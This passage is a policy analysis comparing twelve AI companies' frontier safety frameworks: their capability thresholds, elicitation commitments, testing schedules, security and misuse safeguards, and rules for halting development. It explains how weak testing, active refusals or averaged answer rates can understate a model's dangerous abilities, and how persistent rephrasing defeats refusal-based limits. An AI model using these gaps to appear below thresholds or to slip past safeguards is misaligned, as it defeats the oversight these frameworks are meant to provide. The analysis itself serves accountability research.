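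The order of the groups reverses for automated AI research. Anthropic regards its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. It defines doubling as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, they make a ninefold gain, and doubling the speed would raise that to 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the observed rate with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It spelled much of this out in April 2026, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity.

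One of the two versions of OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement is similarly exact. It describes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could replace any team at Google that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Among the late adopters, Microsoft refers to "majorly accelerating" AI research and Amazon to fully automating it, but neither gives a rate or a baseline year.

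One likely reason for the extra precision is that a developer can measure how fast its own researchers work, whereas it cannot stage a weapons programme. But outsiders can't see those measurements. Anthropic's rule also depends on whether automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

### Three frameworks without thresholds

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not state a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each harm a model's abilities might cause, from low to very high. NVIDIA calculates risk as likelihood × severity × observability, where observability presumably means how easily someone would notice the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the SaferAI study that scored all twelve companies, gave Cohere the highest mark,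 75%, for putting the most severe and probable risks first.

Ratings like these describe a model in a particular use. The same model might rate low as an office assistant for a bank's employees and high as a public chatbot, because more people could misuse the chatbot. This approach makes sense for companies that mainly serve other businesses. It also considers how likely harm is, which the CBRN thresholds mostly leave out.

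Ratings are harder to check, though. Two assessors can disagree about whether a harm's likelihood is medium or high, and the ratings don't describe a level of ability that outsiders could compare with a model's test scores. Multiplying the ratings can also give very different risks the same score. On a hypothetical scale of 1 to 5, a catastrophe with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores the same as a nuisance with severity 1 and likelihood 5. NVIDIA does consider a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, but Stelling and colleagues saw no connection between the company's formula and particular scenarios of harm.

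Cohere explains some of its omissions. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and model self-replication because it considers research on their likelihood immature and lacking in clear theories of how the harm would occur. Several other developers have written thresholds despite the same limited evidence.

Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons, and METR found that it includes a condition for halting deployment. But the framework sets no capability threshold, so whether that condition applies depends on the company's overall view of the risk.

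### xAI's numbers

xAI supplies the part that all seven CBRN thresholds in the table lack, a test result that counts. It will accept the risk of deploying a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. For loss of control, the limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

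Both limits measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model that knows little biology but answers 10% of the restricted questions, mostly wrongly, would fail xAI's test, while a model that could guide a novice through an entire attack but refuses 96% of the time would pass. If someone stole the second model's weights and removed its safeguards, its refusal rate would no longer matter.

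The numbers are also less strict than they look. Suppose a user rephrases a restricted question 20 times, and each version independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This is only a rough illustration because real attempts aren't independent, but it suggests that an average answer rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could obtain. On MASK, a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass.

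The Future of Life Institute also points out in its grading notes that neither limit is tied to a threat scenario. This is odd for biology, because xAI has published such a scenario. Its framework identifies five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon at which its models must withhold detailed help, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best risk model in any of the twelve frameworks. xAI has not set an answer rate for each step, though it could have.

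Whether xAI's numeric limits are more specific than OpenAI's prose depends on what an outsider wants to know. xAI's limits lack a threat model, but a reader given the score can tell at once whether the model passed. MASK is public, so anyone with access to the model can also repeat that test, although only xAI and its partners can repeat the biology one. OpenAI's prose describes whom OpenAI is worried about and what it thinks they might do, but not which score would show that a model had reached the threshold. The prose is more useful for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, because xAI's figures cannot show that a model has become dangerous. The figures would work better as a check on safeguards, alongside a capability threshold.

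METR's count of nine frameworks with capability thresholds is therefore probably one too high. A draft of xAI's framework contained such thresholds, but the company dropped them from the final version. SaferAI's scores have a related problem. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and they give a minimum refusal rate as an example of what they wanted. xAI's answer rate looks very much like one, though Stelling and colleagues may have counted it as a measure of risk instead.

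xAI sets no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. It relies on its models' basic refusals, citing outside testers' finding that the models were less capable than a human professional. That comparison could serve as a qualitative threshold if xAI committed to acting once a model matched a professional.

### Magic's deferred threshold

Magic postponed most of the work of defining thresholds until its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability. At that point, its AGI Readiness Policy requires it to build full evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which it promises to develop with experts before it deploys frontier coding models. Until then, the policy's levels, including a tenfold cost reduction, are only illustrations.

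This is a reasonable way for a start-up to save money. Detailed tests for biological or cyber risk are expensive, and they are probably unnecessary for a model that can barely program. The trigger is also quite specific, since anyone with access to the model could run the benchmark.

The weakness is that reaching the trigger score requires Magic to write tests, so readers cannot know in advance what level of danger would count as too high. The score measures programming, which is plausible as an early sign of cyber ability or automated research but is a poor guide to biology. Magic's policy was still in its first version in December 2025. This is consistent with its models not having reached 50%, but also with their having passed it while the new evaluations were unfinished. Outsiders would need a published score to tell which.

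Other companies, including safety-adjacent ones, also postpone thresholds. OpenAI keeps a list of "research categories", such as a model's ability to replicate itself, which it says need more study before it can measure them rigorously. Google DeepMind described its 2025 thresholds for misalignment as illustrative. xAI plans to add limits tied to other benchmarks. None of the three gives a score or date at which it will set final thresholds, so Magic is the most specific of the four on this point.

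### Meta's checkpoints

Meta's 2025 framework defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A developer can read that phrase very narrowly, because a model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if a rival's model could enable it too. The April 2026 version mostly uses "substantially contribute" instead, which is easier to satisfy but no better defined. Meta calls the new version significantly updated and more rigorous, which is fair for cyber risk.

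Meta begins with simple competition-style hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a single weakly defended target to find hidden text. It gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle. If the model's success rate by this measure is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta concludes that the model's cyber risk is "moderate or lower". If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and delays deployment until it has run harder tests.

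The checkpoint is more sensitive than the figure of 75% suggests. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a model reaches the checkpoint when

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, so *p* ≈ 0.13.

A model that solves these puzzles about one time in eight would therefore trigger the harder tests. This threshold suits the early tests because Meta designed them to rule danger out. For that, Meta needs only a score below which danger is implausible, not the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous.

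Meta also sets criteria for the harder tests. One example of a "high" result is breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish, within ten attempts, without setting off standard defences. Another is a working demonstration that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta says it is looking for "reliable and consistent success", but one completed challenge is enough in the network example, so it's unclear how many successes Meta would require. Meta also chooses the puzzles and writes that it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, so a score of 75% means little unless readers know how hard the puzzles were.

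Meta counts large-scale fraud as a cyber risk and describes how it will develop tests and thresholds for it, but sets none. For loss of control, Meta has a capability checkpoint followed by more realistic tests, much as it does for hacking.

Meta sets no such checkpoint for chemical and biological risk, and gives no test score that would trigger action. It lists threat scenarios and some of the abilities that would enable them, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology. It promises a mix of automated tests, red-teaming and human studies, and will compare the results with expert performance where possible. Meta calls threat modelling in this area "intrinsically difficult" and withholds some details of its scenarios for security reasons, either of which could explain the missing score. It does publish some figures about biology, but like xAI's answer rate, they measure safeguards. As an illustration,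 it says a model above the "moderate" level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a biological benchmark called BioTIER, and 40% of the time under attack.

### How the scores divide

Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or below on SaferAI's criterion for quantitative thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as the typical vague phrase, because companies use it without specifying what counts as meaningful. Both groups have this problem. Only three of the twelve companies are safety-adjacent, so late adopters make up at least five of the eight low scorers and at least one of the four higher scorers.

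On qualitative thresholds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta share the top score of 50%, for setting tiers that call for different responses. Google DeepMind received 25% because most of its thresholds had a single level. Version 3.1 of its framework also has a lower tier, for significant but not severe harm. The Future of Life Institute notes that the thresholds are all qualitative, and that Google DeepMind does not detail what separates severe from significant harm.

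Scores are even lower for risk tolerance. On SaferAI's combined criteria for setting one, Meta leads with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost every other company scores below 10%. Some companies do quantify the harm they have in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher than xAI's $1 billion. Neither company attaches a numerical probability to its figures, so two developers could publish the same definition while one accepted a 10% chance of such harm and the other only 0.01%.

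## What testing effort the frameworks promise

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, but testers see only what it does in their tests. The gap between the two depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's abilities. A company that makes little effort to do this can set a strict threshold, report its results honestly and still conclude that a dangerous model falls below it.

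Suppose a company promises stronger protection for any model that can solve half of a set of 100 hacking exercises, of which 40 are easy, 40 medium and 20 hard. Its testers first paste each exercise into a model's prompt and accept a single answer. The model solves 40% of the easy exercises and 5% of the medium ones. The testers then give it a terminal, where it can run its code, read the error messages and try to fix the mistakes. This raises the rates to 80% and 20%. Finally, they allow ten attempts at each exercise. If every attempt is independent, the chance of solving a medium exercise at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, while the hard exercises all remain unsolved.

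| Set-up | Easy (of 40) | Medium (of 40) | Hard (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18% |
| Terminal, one attempt | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40% |
| Terminal, ten attempts | 40 | 36 | 0 | 76% |

The company could truthfully report that this model scored 18%, well under the threshold, or 76%, well over it. If the model refused half the exercises in the first set-up, its score would drop to about 9%, although its abilities would be unchanged.

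More attempts don't always make a test more realistic, because the right amount of effort depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a computer usually sees at once whether an attempt has worked, so they can easily try ten times. Advice that is right one time in ten is much less useful to someone growing a pathogen, who may wait weeks for a result and not learn which step failed. A framework that promises only to test "fully" doesn't specify how much effort the developer will make for each kind of attacker.

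### Who promises what

A company can promise to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to give the model tools and further training, to match the resources of a realistic attacker, and to repeat the tests on a schedule. It can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. For example, it might test a model that never refuses but has no access to a terminal, or it might remove refusals and add tools but spend only an afternoon on work that an attacker would spend months on.

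METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. It found none in the frameworks of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The table shows the four promises separately. It draws on wording that METR collected in December 2025 and, for Magic's and G42's schedules, on the notes of Stelling and colleagues. The last two columns give SaferAI's scores for testing effort and for how often the company promises to test. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA make none of the four promises and score 0% in both columns.

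| Company | Without refusals | Tools and further training | Realistic attacker | Schedule | Effort | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Yes | Yes, with basic training as a minimum | Yes | Six months, or fourfold growth in effective compute | 75% | 100% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Best available tools; training depends on expected access | Yes | No interval; new or changed deployments | 90% | 0% |
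| Google DeepMind | Not stated | "Seek to equip" the model with tools | Not stated | No interval; new or materially stronger models | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Training or tools | Yes | Six months | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Internal results at least every six months | 50% | 50% |
| Meta (2025 version) | Not stated | "Seeks to account for" attackers' tools | Partly | No interval | 50% | 0% |
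| Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No interval; before release and major updates | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | No | No | No | Quarterly, or sixfold growth in performance | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | No | No | No | Quarterly | 0% | 50% |

Only Anthropic made all four promises, and it has since replaced the policy that contained them. Three companies promise to deal with refusals. OpenAI's wording is the easiest to check because it requires a version of the model with a "negligible" refusal rate on the relevant tests, and testers can count refusals.

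OpenAI commits less firmly to further training. It says testers should adapt their methods to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by training a model further if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers instead had to assume that the weights could be stolen. This matters for a model that a company intends to keep on its own servers, because a thief could train the stolen copy however they liked.

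### Microsoft's clause and Google DeepMind's

SaferAI's top score for effort requires a company to justify why its methods would find at least as much ability as an attacker could, and to give details such as the computing power it spends on further training. The safety-adjacent developers average 72% and the late adopters 22%. This gap is much larger than the one in overall scores, but it comes mostly from the five late adopters that scored 0%. Among the companies that say anything about elicitation, the ranking is less predictable.

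Microsoft, a late adopter, ties with Anthropic at 75%. Its framework promises "concerted efforts" and lists methods such as training the model on the ability under test, having several copies work together, automatically improving the prompts, and connecting whichever tools raise performance most. It also says testers should extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to the attackers in its threat models. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly said that researchers should have enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers".

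Anthropic set a minimum of basic training to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Microsoft's clause doesn't mention refusals, and it offers further training and better prompting as alternatives, so a team could skip the training. But Microsoft names more techniques, and neither company says how much effort is required. An outsider could ask either one whether it had used tools, but could not tell from the text whether a week of work was enough.

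Microsoft's clause is evidence that a developer can write a good testing commitment without long-standing ties to safety researchers. The necessary knowledge was public by February 2025, and a company with Microsoft's staff could apply it. The clause is weaker evidence of what Naver or Magic could have done, but describing the methods takes only a paragraph, which a small company could have borrowed.

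Google DeepMind's clause is looser, despite the company's expertise. It says "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", where scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. "Seek to" commits the company only to trying, and "appropriate" leaves the amount up to the company. The stated aim is only to make it "more likely" that the tests cover systems people will probably build with the model. Ordinary product developers build such systems too, so the clause doesn't commit Google DeepMind to matching a determined attacker. Meta's 2025 wording was similarly tentative, but it referred to the tools a particular threat actor might use. Its 2026 version is firmer in places, such as the ten attempts it allows at each hacking puzzle.

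Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of its models' dangerous abilities. Read literally, this is the most demanding promise, but Amazon doesn't say what makes an evaluation maximal, and SaferAI gave the promise 25%.

The zeros mean different things for different developers. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so their frameworks have no threshold that a weak test could miss. Magic has postponed its detailed tests until its models can program well. Neither reason applies to xAI, which relies on exact numerical limits. Its answer rate means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to get answers.

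### When companies repeat the tests

A model's abilities can grow after release, even if its weights stay the same, because people keep building better tools around it. A testing schedule commits the company to reassessing those abilities.

The gap between the two groups nearly disappears on testing effort. In SaferAI's scores for testing frequency, the safety-adjacent developers average 37% and the late adopters 29%, but four of the five companies that score 50% or more are late adopters. METR finds a testing schedule in nine frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which SaferAI scores at 0%. METR accepts stages such as "before deployment", whereas SaferAI wants a regular interval, ideally combined with a trigger based on computing power.

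Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment once a model had reached four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or once six months of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the methods. Anthropic measured the six months by the calendar, explaining that it could not yet measure the improvements themselves. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment earlier.

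The 2026 versions organise the timing around Risk Reports, which describe a model's capabilities, the threats it could pose and the measures against them. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the reports. Anyone can check whether a report has appeared within six months, whereas under the old rule only Anthropic could check whether it had run a test. But the deadline doesn't determine how much new testing a report must contain, so a company could meet it with results from an earlier round.

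Naver aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. If performance rose steadily, it would have to grow by a factor of 6⁴ = 1,296 a year for the sixfold trigger to come before the quarterly test. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's fourfold rule was 4² = 16. In both cases, the fixed schedule determines most test dates, and the growth trigger matters mainly when a much larger model arrives between two tests.

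SaferAI gave Naver 90% for its quarterly testing rule, which seems generous. Naver calls quarterly testing its "goal" and does not promise any elicitation. A company that uses the same plain prompts every quarter will keep underestimating what its model can do.

Microsoft's six-month interval applies to what it calls a leading indicator assessment, an initial screening used to decide whether a model needs deeper tests. Anthropic's interval triggered the deeper tests. Microsoft's approach takes less work and is probably adequate if the screening is sensitive, but a model that wrongly passes could go without a full test indefinitely. Microsoft gives the right reason for repeating the screening, which is to catch gains from further training and new tools.

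Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from the late adopters, replacing the set interval in its first framework with "regular" evaluations. Version 3.0 calls for a risk assessment when a new model is first deployed externally, and again for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". OpenAI also ties testing to events, such as releasing a frontier model or significantly changing how people can use an existing one.

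Rules like these are better than SaferAI's scores of 10% and 0% suggest. A developer that releases a stronger model every two months will test more often under an event rule than under a rule that requires tests every six months. But an event rule based on the developer's own releases can miss improvements made by outsiders. If someone publishes a tool that makes last year's model much better at hacking, a calendar rule would require a new test, but the event rule might not.

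### G42's presumption

G42 begins with preliminary tests that take little effort. It also presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" the threshold. G42 promises in-depth tests only if the preliminary ones can't rule out a dangerous ability.

This shortcut is mostly sensible for a company behind the frontier. Suppose G42 trains a model for Arabic-speaking office workers that knows less biology and programs worse than a model that specialists spent months testing and found harmless. Hiring more specialists to repeat the tests would very likely waste their time, and there aren't many of them. The shortcut also becomes harder to use as G42's models improve, because fewer models will be both stronger than its own and found harmless.

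The comparison could still fail in several ways. A specialised model may do badly on general benchmarks but very well at one dangerous task. G42 limits this risk by requiring "relevant" benchmarks, but it also plans to work on biological design tools, for which it acknowledges there is less research on evaluation. The conclusion about the comparison model may be out of date, particularly if its testers worked before good tools existed. The other company may also have judged its model against a different threshold from G42's.

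Refusals could also mislead G42, because a model that declines to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on a biology benchmark even if it knows the answers. Further training can also change which model scores higher. If G42's model scores 35% and the comparison model 40%, but training on the task raises them to 65% and 50%, the presumption would have cleared the model that turned out to be more capable. G42 does promise elicitation that overcomes refusals, so it could avoid much of this by applying those methods before making the comparison. Requiring the other company's tests to be recent and G42 to use the same set-up would also help.

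The reasoning isn't peculiar to late adopters. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that wasn't "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one needed no further testing. Anthropic was comparing its models with its own, so it knew how thorough the earlier tests had been. G42 has to rely on what another company publishes. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the rule is not purely a late adopter's invention either.)

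### Promise and practice in 2026

The Future of Life Institute recorded how five of the twelve companies tested a recent flagship model: Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Muse Spark from Meta and Grok 4.1 from xAI. It did not cover Microsoft, G42 or Naver, the late adopters with the most specific testing clauses, so its records don't show whether those companies follow them.

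OpenAI's practice broadly matches its high score. It gave GPT-5.5 a Linux computer with hacking tools installed and counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. For open-ended searches for flaws in widely used software, it let the model use a lot of computing power. It also gave outside researchers versions of the model that refused requests less often.

Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.7 that had not been trained to be harmless, and gave the model specialist biology software and extra time to reason. Anthropic's cyber tests were less exhaustive because they used default settings without extended reasoning, although the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. The model solved 96% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a single attempt, so more effort could have raised the score only slightly.

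Meta put more effort into testing than its tentative 2025 wording required. It allowed up to 30 attempts at each Cybench challenge and ran its chemical and biological tests on a version of Muse Spark without the usual refusals. It ran the most sensitive of these tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, so the result was a lower bound on the model's capability. This limitation did no harm, because the model still reached Meta's "high" risk level before safeguards. Weak elicitation can only make a model look less dangerous than it is, so it matters when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold.

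Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all decided that their models needed stronger protection against CBRN weapons misuse, but Google DeepMind did not reach that conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested the model with Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason, but the index's entry on its elicitation lists no version with refusals removed. The company found that the model gave accurate, usable information, but that its instructions for critical stages weren't complete enough. If refusals were still active, they could account for some of the missing detail. A less capable model or a higher threshold could equally explain the different verdict, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

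Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show why testers should try several set-ups. The model did significantly worse on cyber tasks with Deep Think than without it, so a company that tested only with Deep Think, supposedly the strongest setting, would have underestimated the model. Google DeepMind tested both settings and reported that the model had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks, but not the threshold itself.

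Google DeepMind also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Even a thorough test is weaker evidence about a model that the company later changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested.

None of the five ran a human uplift trial on these flagship models. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6, and an independent laboratory had included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. A trial would be the most direct test of most CBRN thresholds, but running one for every new model would take time and money. None of the elicitation clauses in METR's comparison explicitly requires one.

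The index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, although SaferAI scored their promises on testing effort at 75%, 90% and 50% respectively. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the grade also covers testing by outsiders. Still, they suggest that Google DeepMind's testing is better than its framework promises. The company could easily strengthen that promise by writing down what it already does.

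xAI is the clearest case of practice without a promise. It removed safeguards from Grok 4.1 before testing it for dangerous knowledge, a step that would have earned it some credit if its framework had required it. Reviewers still criticised its elicitation as weak and pointed out that it had published no results on automated AI research. Since xAI has promised no particular effort, it could test its next model with every refusal in place and remain within its framework.

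## How safeguards depend on thresholds

A test showing that a model has reached a threshold protects people only if the company has said what it will do next. Under the full promise that Stelling and colleagues describe, if an indicator of risk reaches a stated level, the company's controls must also reach a stated level. If they can't, the company must stop work on the model until they can.

A developer might write, "If a model solves half of our hacking exercises, a criminal gang must be very unlikely to succeed in stealing its weights. Until we meet that standard, we will not train the model further." Without the condition about exercises, the developer could put off the extra security indefinitely. The mention of a criminal gang sets how strong the security must be, since otherwise any security measure would count. If the last sentence were missing, the developer could keep training the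 model while it improved its security.

Stopping the gang is a target, a result that the controls must achieve. A measure is something the company does to reach a target, such as encrypting the weights. Outsiders can check a measure more easily than a target, but the measure may not achieve much. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the key, for instance. Stelling and colleagues score targets and measures separately for security, which protects the weights from theft, and for safeguards against misuse. The table shows these scores, with targets judged on their description in words.

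| Company | Security target | Security measures | Misuse target | Misuse measures | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| G42 | 90% | 34% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 49% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 74% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
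| xAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 19% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 30% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Magic | 50% | 6% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 19% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| *Mean, three safety-adjacent developers* | 45% | 35% | 58% | 40% | 37% |
| *Mean, nine late adopters* | 44% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 26% |

The two groups score equally on security targets. A late adopter, G42, has the highest score, and OpenAI ties with Naver for the lowest. The safety-adjacent developers lead mainly on misuse, where their average is about twice that of the late adopters for both targets and measures. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow established security practices from ordinary cybersecurity but have no similar precedent for safeguards against AI misuse.

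### Matching safeguards to levels

G42 comes closest to the full if-then structure for security. It ties its security to capability levels, and one of its targets is that criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups should be "highly unlikely" to obtain a model's weights. An outsider can see from this which attackers G42 means to stop, and state-sponsored groups are about as hard to stop as any a company could name. The measures are less convincing than the target, because G42 scored 50% for how precisely it defines them but only 10% for evidence that they would be enough.

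Google DeepMind takes its security levels from the research organisation RAND, which ranks security from 1 to 5 by the strength of the attackers it should stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for "SL2+", slightly above RAND's second level, when a model crosses the threshold for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It calls for the third level when a model greatly accelerates AI research, and the fourth when a model automates it.

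Google DeepMind calls for more security for models that can help with research than for models that can help with a biological weapon. It reasons that someone who stole a research model could use it to build more powerful models, and so gain other dangerous abilities. Few companies explain their choice of security level. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the highest score, 50%, for connecting its thresholds and safeguards to an account of how harm could occur.

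Google DeepMind's scheme is looser than the numbered levels suggest. The company only recommends the levels, and it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures in RAND's report. This helps explain why it scored 75% for its security target and 25% for its measures. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the stricter SL2+ standard but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

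OpenAI has the opposite strengths. Its "High" models need safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development, while its "Critical" models need safeguards against severe harm even during development. OpenAI earned the top score for misuse targets because it says its safeguards should resist attempts to get around them, detect harmful use, and restrict risky abilities to vetted users. It describes its security measures for "High" models in detail but declines to say how much security would be sufficient, so it scored 10% on security targets.

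OpenAI gives no comparable detail about security for "Critical" models. This omission matters more now that Astra has reached that level for cybersecurity. Other frameworks also give less detail about their highest levels, where safeguards matter most. G42 describes its safeguards against misuse for Levels 1 to 3 but not for Level 4. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed security measures in six areas for its second safety level, described only the desired outcomes for the third, and set no security target for the fourth. Lower-level safeguards are easier to describe because developers already use most of them.

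Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar gap. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its third-level protections. For novel weapons, it promises measures "at least as strong", applied to a wider range of uses. A model that reached the higher threshold would therefore trigger broader safeguards, but not clearly stronger ones.

Meta's wording is slightly weaker at its top level. Meta (2025) originally limited access to a "Critical" model to a small number of experts, and access to a "High" one to a core research team. But it promised to prevent theft of the "Critical" model only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it didn't attach to the "High" one. In April 2026, Meta kept this qualification and replaced both access limits with "protocols for heightened access controls", which are harder to check.

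Meta has become more specific about misuse. In 2025 it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them well, and scored 10%. It now says its safeguards must withstand realistic attacks for each kind of release. If Meta publishes a model's weights, for example, the safeguards must withstand further training by an attacker, which is a demanding standard.

Microsoft ties particular security measures to capability levels for high-risk models and scored 75% for how precisely it defines them. It also lists safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and output monitoring, but doesn't say which apply at which level.

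### Safeguards without a trigger

Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages, including its encryption standard (AES-256 GCM), the certification of the service that stores its encryption keys, and its use of formal methods, which are mathematical checks that software behaves as its designers intended. This earned it the highest score for security measures, 74%, which combines 90% for precision and 50% for evidence that the measures work. However, Amazon doesn't assign the measures to capability levels. When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards", so readers can't tell from these pages what would change.

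Permanent safeguards have an advantage because they don't depend on a test detecting the danger. If testers underestimate a model, a safeguard triggered by a threshold stays off, while Amazon's encryption still protects the weights. Google DeepMind (2025) uses thresholds but says it also applies some protections before a model reaches one and as part of its normal development process.

Amazon's everyday security may be strong enough for the most dangerous model it could build, in which case a threshold would be unnecessary. To show this, Amazon would have to say which attackers its security can stop and why stopping them is enough. Amazon documents its measures but doesn't link them to increasing levels of danger. G42 names the attackers but gives little evidence about its measures, so the two companies' provisions would be much more useful in a single framework.

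xAI lists general safeguards, including safety training, instructions that accompany every conversation, and filters on what goes into and comes out of the model. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI doesn't specify how its numerical limits would trigger or adjust any of them. The limit on restricted biology questions also applies to every model, whether or not the model knows enough to be dangerous. On security, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues gave this 0%, since the sentence would be equally true of a locked office and a military bunker.

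Naver describes no security measures, and according to METR it is the only one of the twelve companies without any provision for protecting model weights. Its framework includes some safeguards for deployed models, but those don't prevent theft. The framework also sets no capability thresholds, so it specifies neither when protection against theft is required nor what that protection would be.

### Halting deployment and halting development

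If its safeguards fall short, a company can withhold a model from users or stop developing it. The right choice depends on the danger. If novices might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, withholding the chatbot is enough as long as nobody steals it. But withholding achieves little when a model might automate AI research, because the developer's own staff would be using it.

METR found that the frameworks of Meta, G42, Microsoft and the three safety-adjacent developers include conditions for halting development as well as conditions for halting deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI have a condition only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have one only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. A company with only a deployment rule could find its model too dangerous to release but continue making it more capable.

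Anthropic's 2025 policy was firmer about development than about deployment. The company committed to pausing training of more capable models if it couldn't protect them, though it no longer pledges to pause regardless of what competitors do. For models already in use, the 2025 policy included a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with withdrawal as a last resort. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the "Critical" level but doesn't discuss withdrawing a model it has already released.

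Google DeepMind scored only 10% for its stopping rule, so the safety-adjacent developers' lead on stopping rules comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR counts the same version of Google DeepMind's framework as having conditions for both kinds of halt, but the score also reflects how clear and binding the conditions are. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

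To score well on this criterion, a company must promise to pause, explain how it would do so before the risk became unacceptable, and explain how it would withdraw a released model. Microsoft, G42 and Amazon all scored 25%, although Microsoft and G42 have conditions for stopping development and Amazon does not.

xAI's 50% looks generous by comparison. The company writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The word "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing, and xAI would also decide which risks it could justify. Still, shutting down a running system is the step that many other frameworks leave out, which may explain some of the credit.

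Meta had one of the plainest stopping rules, at least on its face. Its 2025 table of thresholds paired "Critical" with "Stop development", "High" with "Do not release", and "Moderate" with "Release". The online critique *Meta Frontier AI Framework* called the commitment "very high-level", but the order of steps was fairly clear. If a model seemed able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk, and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add scenarios covering them and assess the model again.

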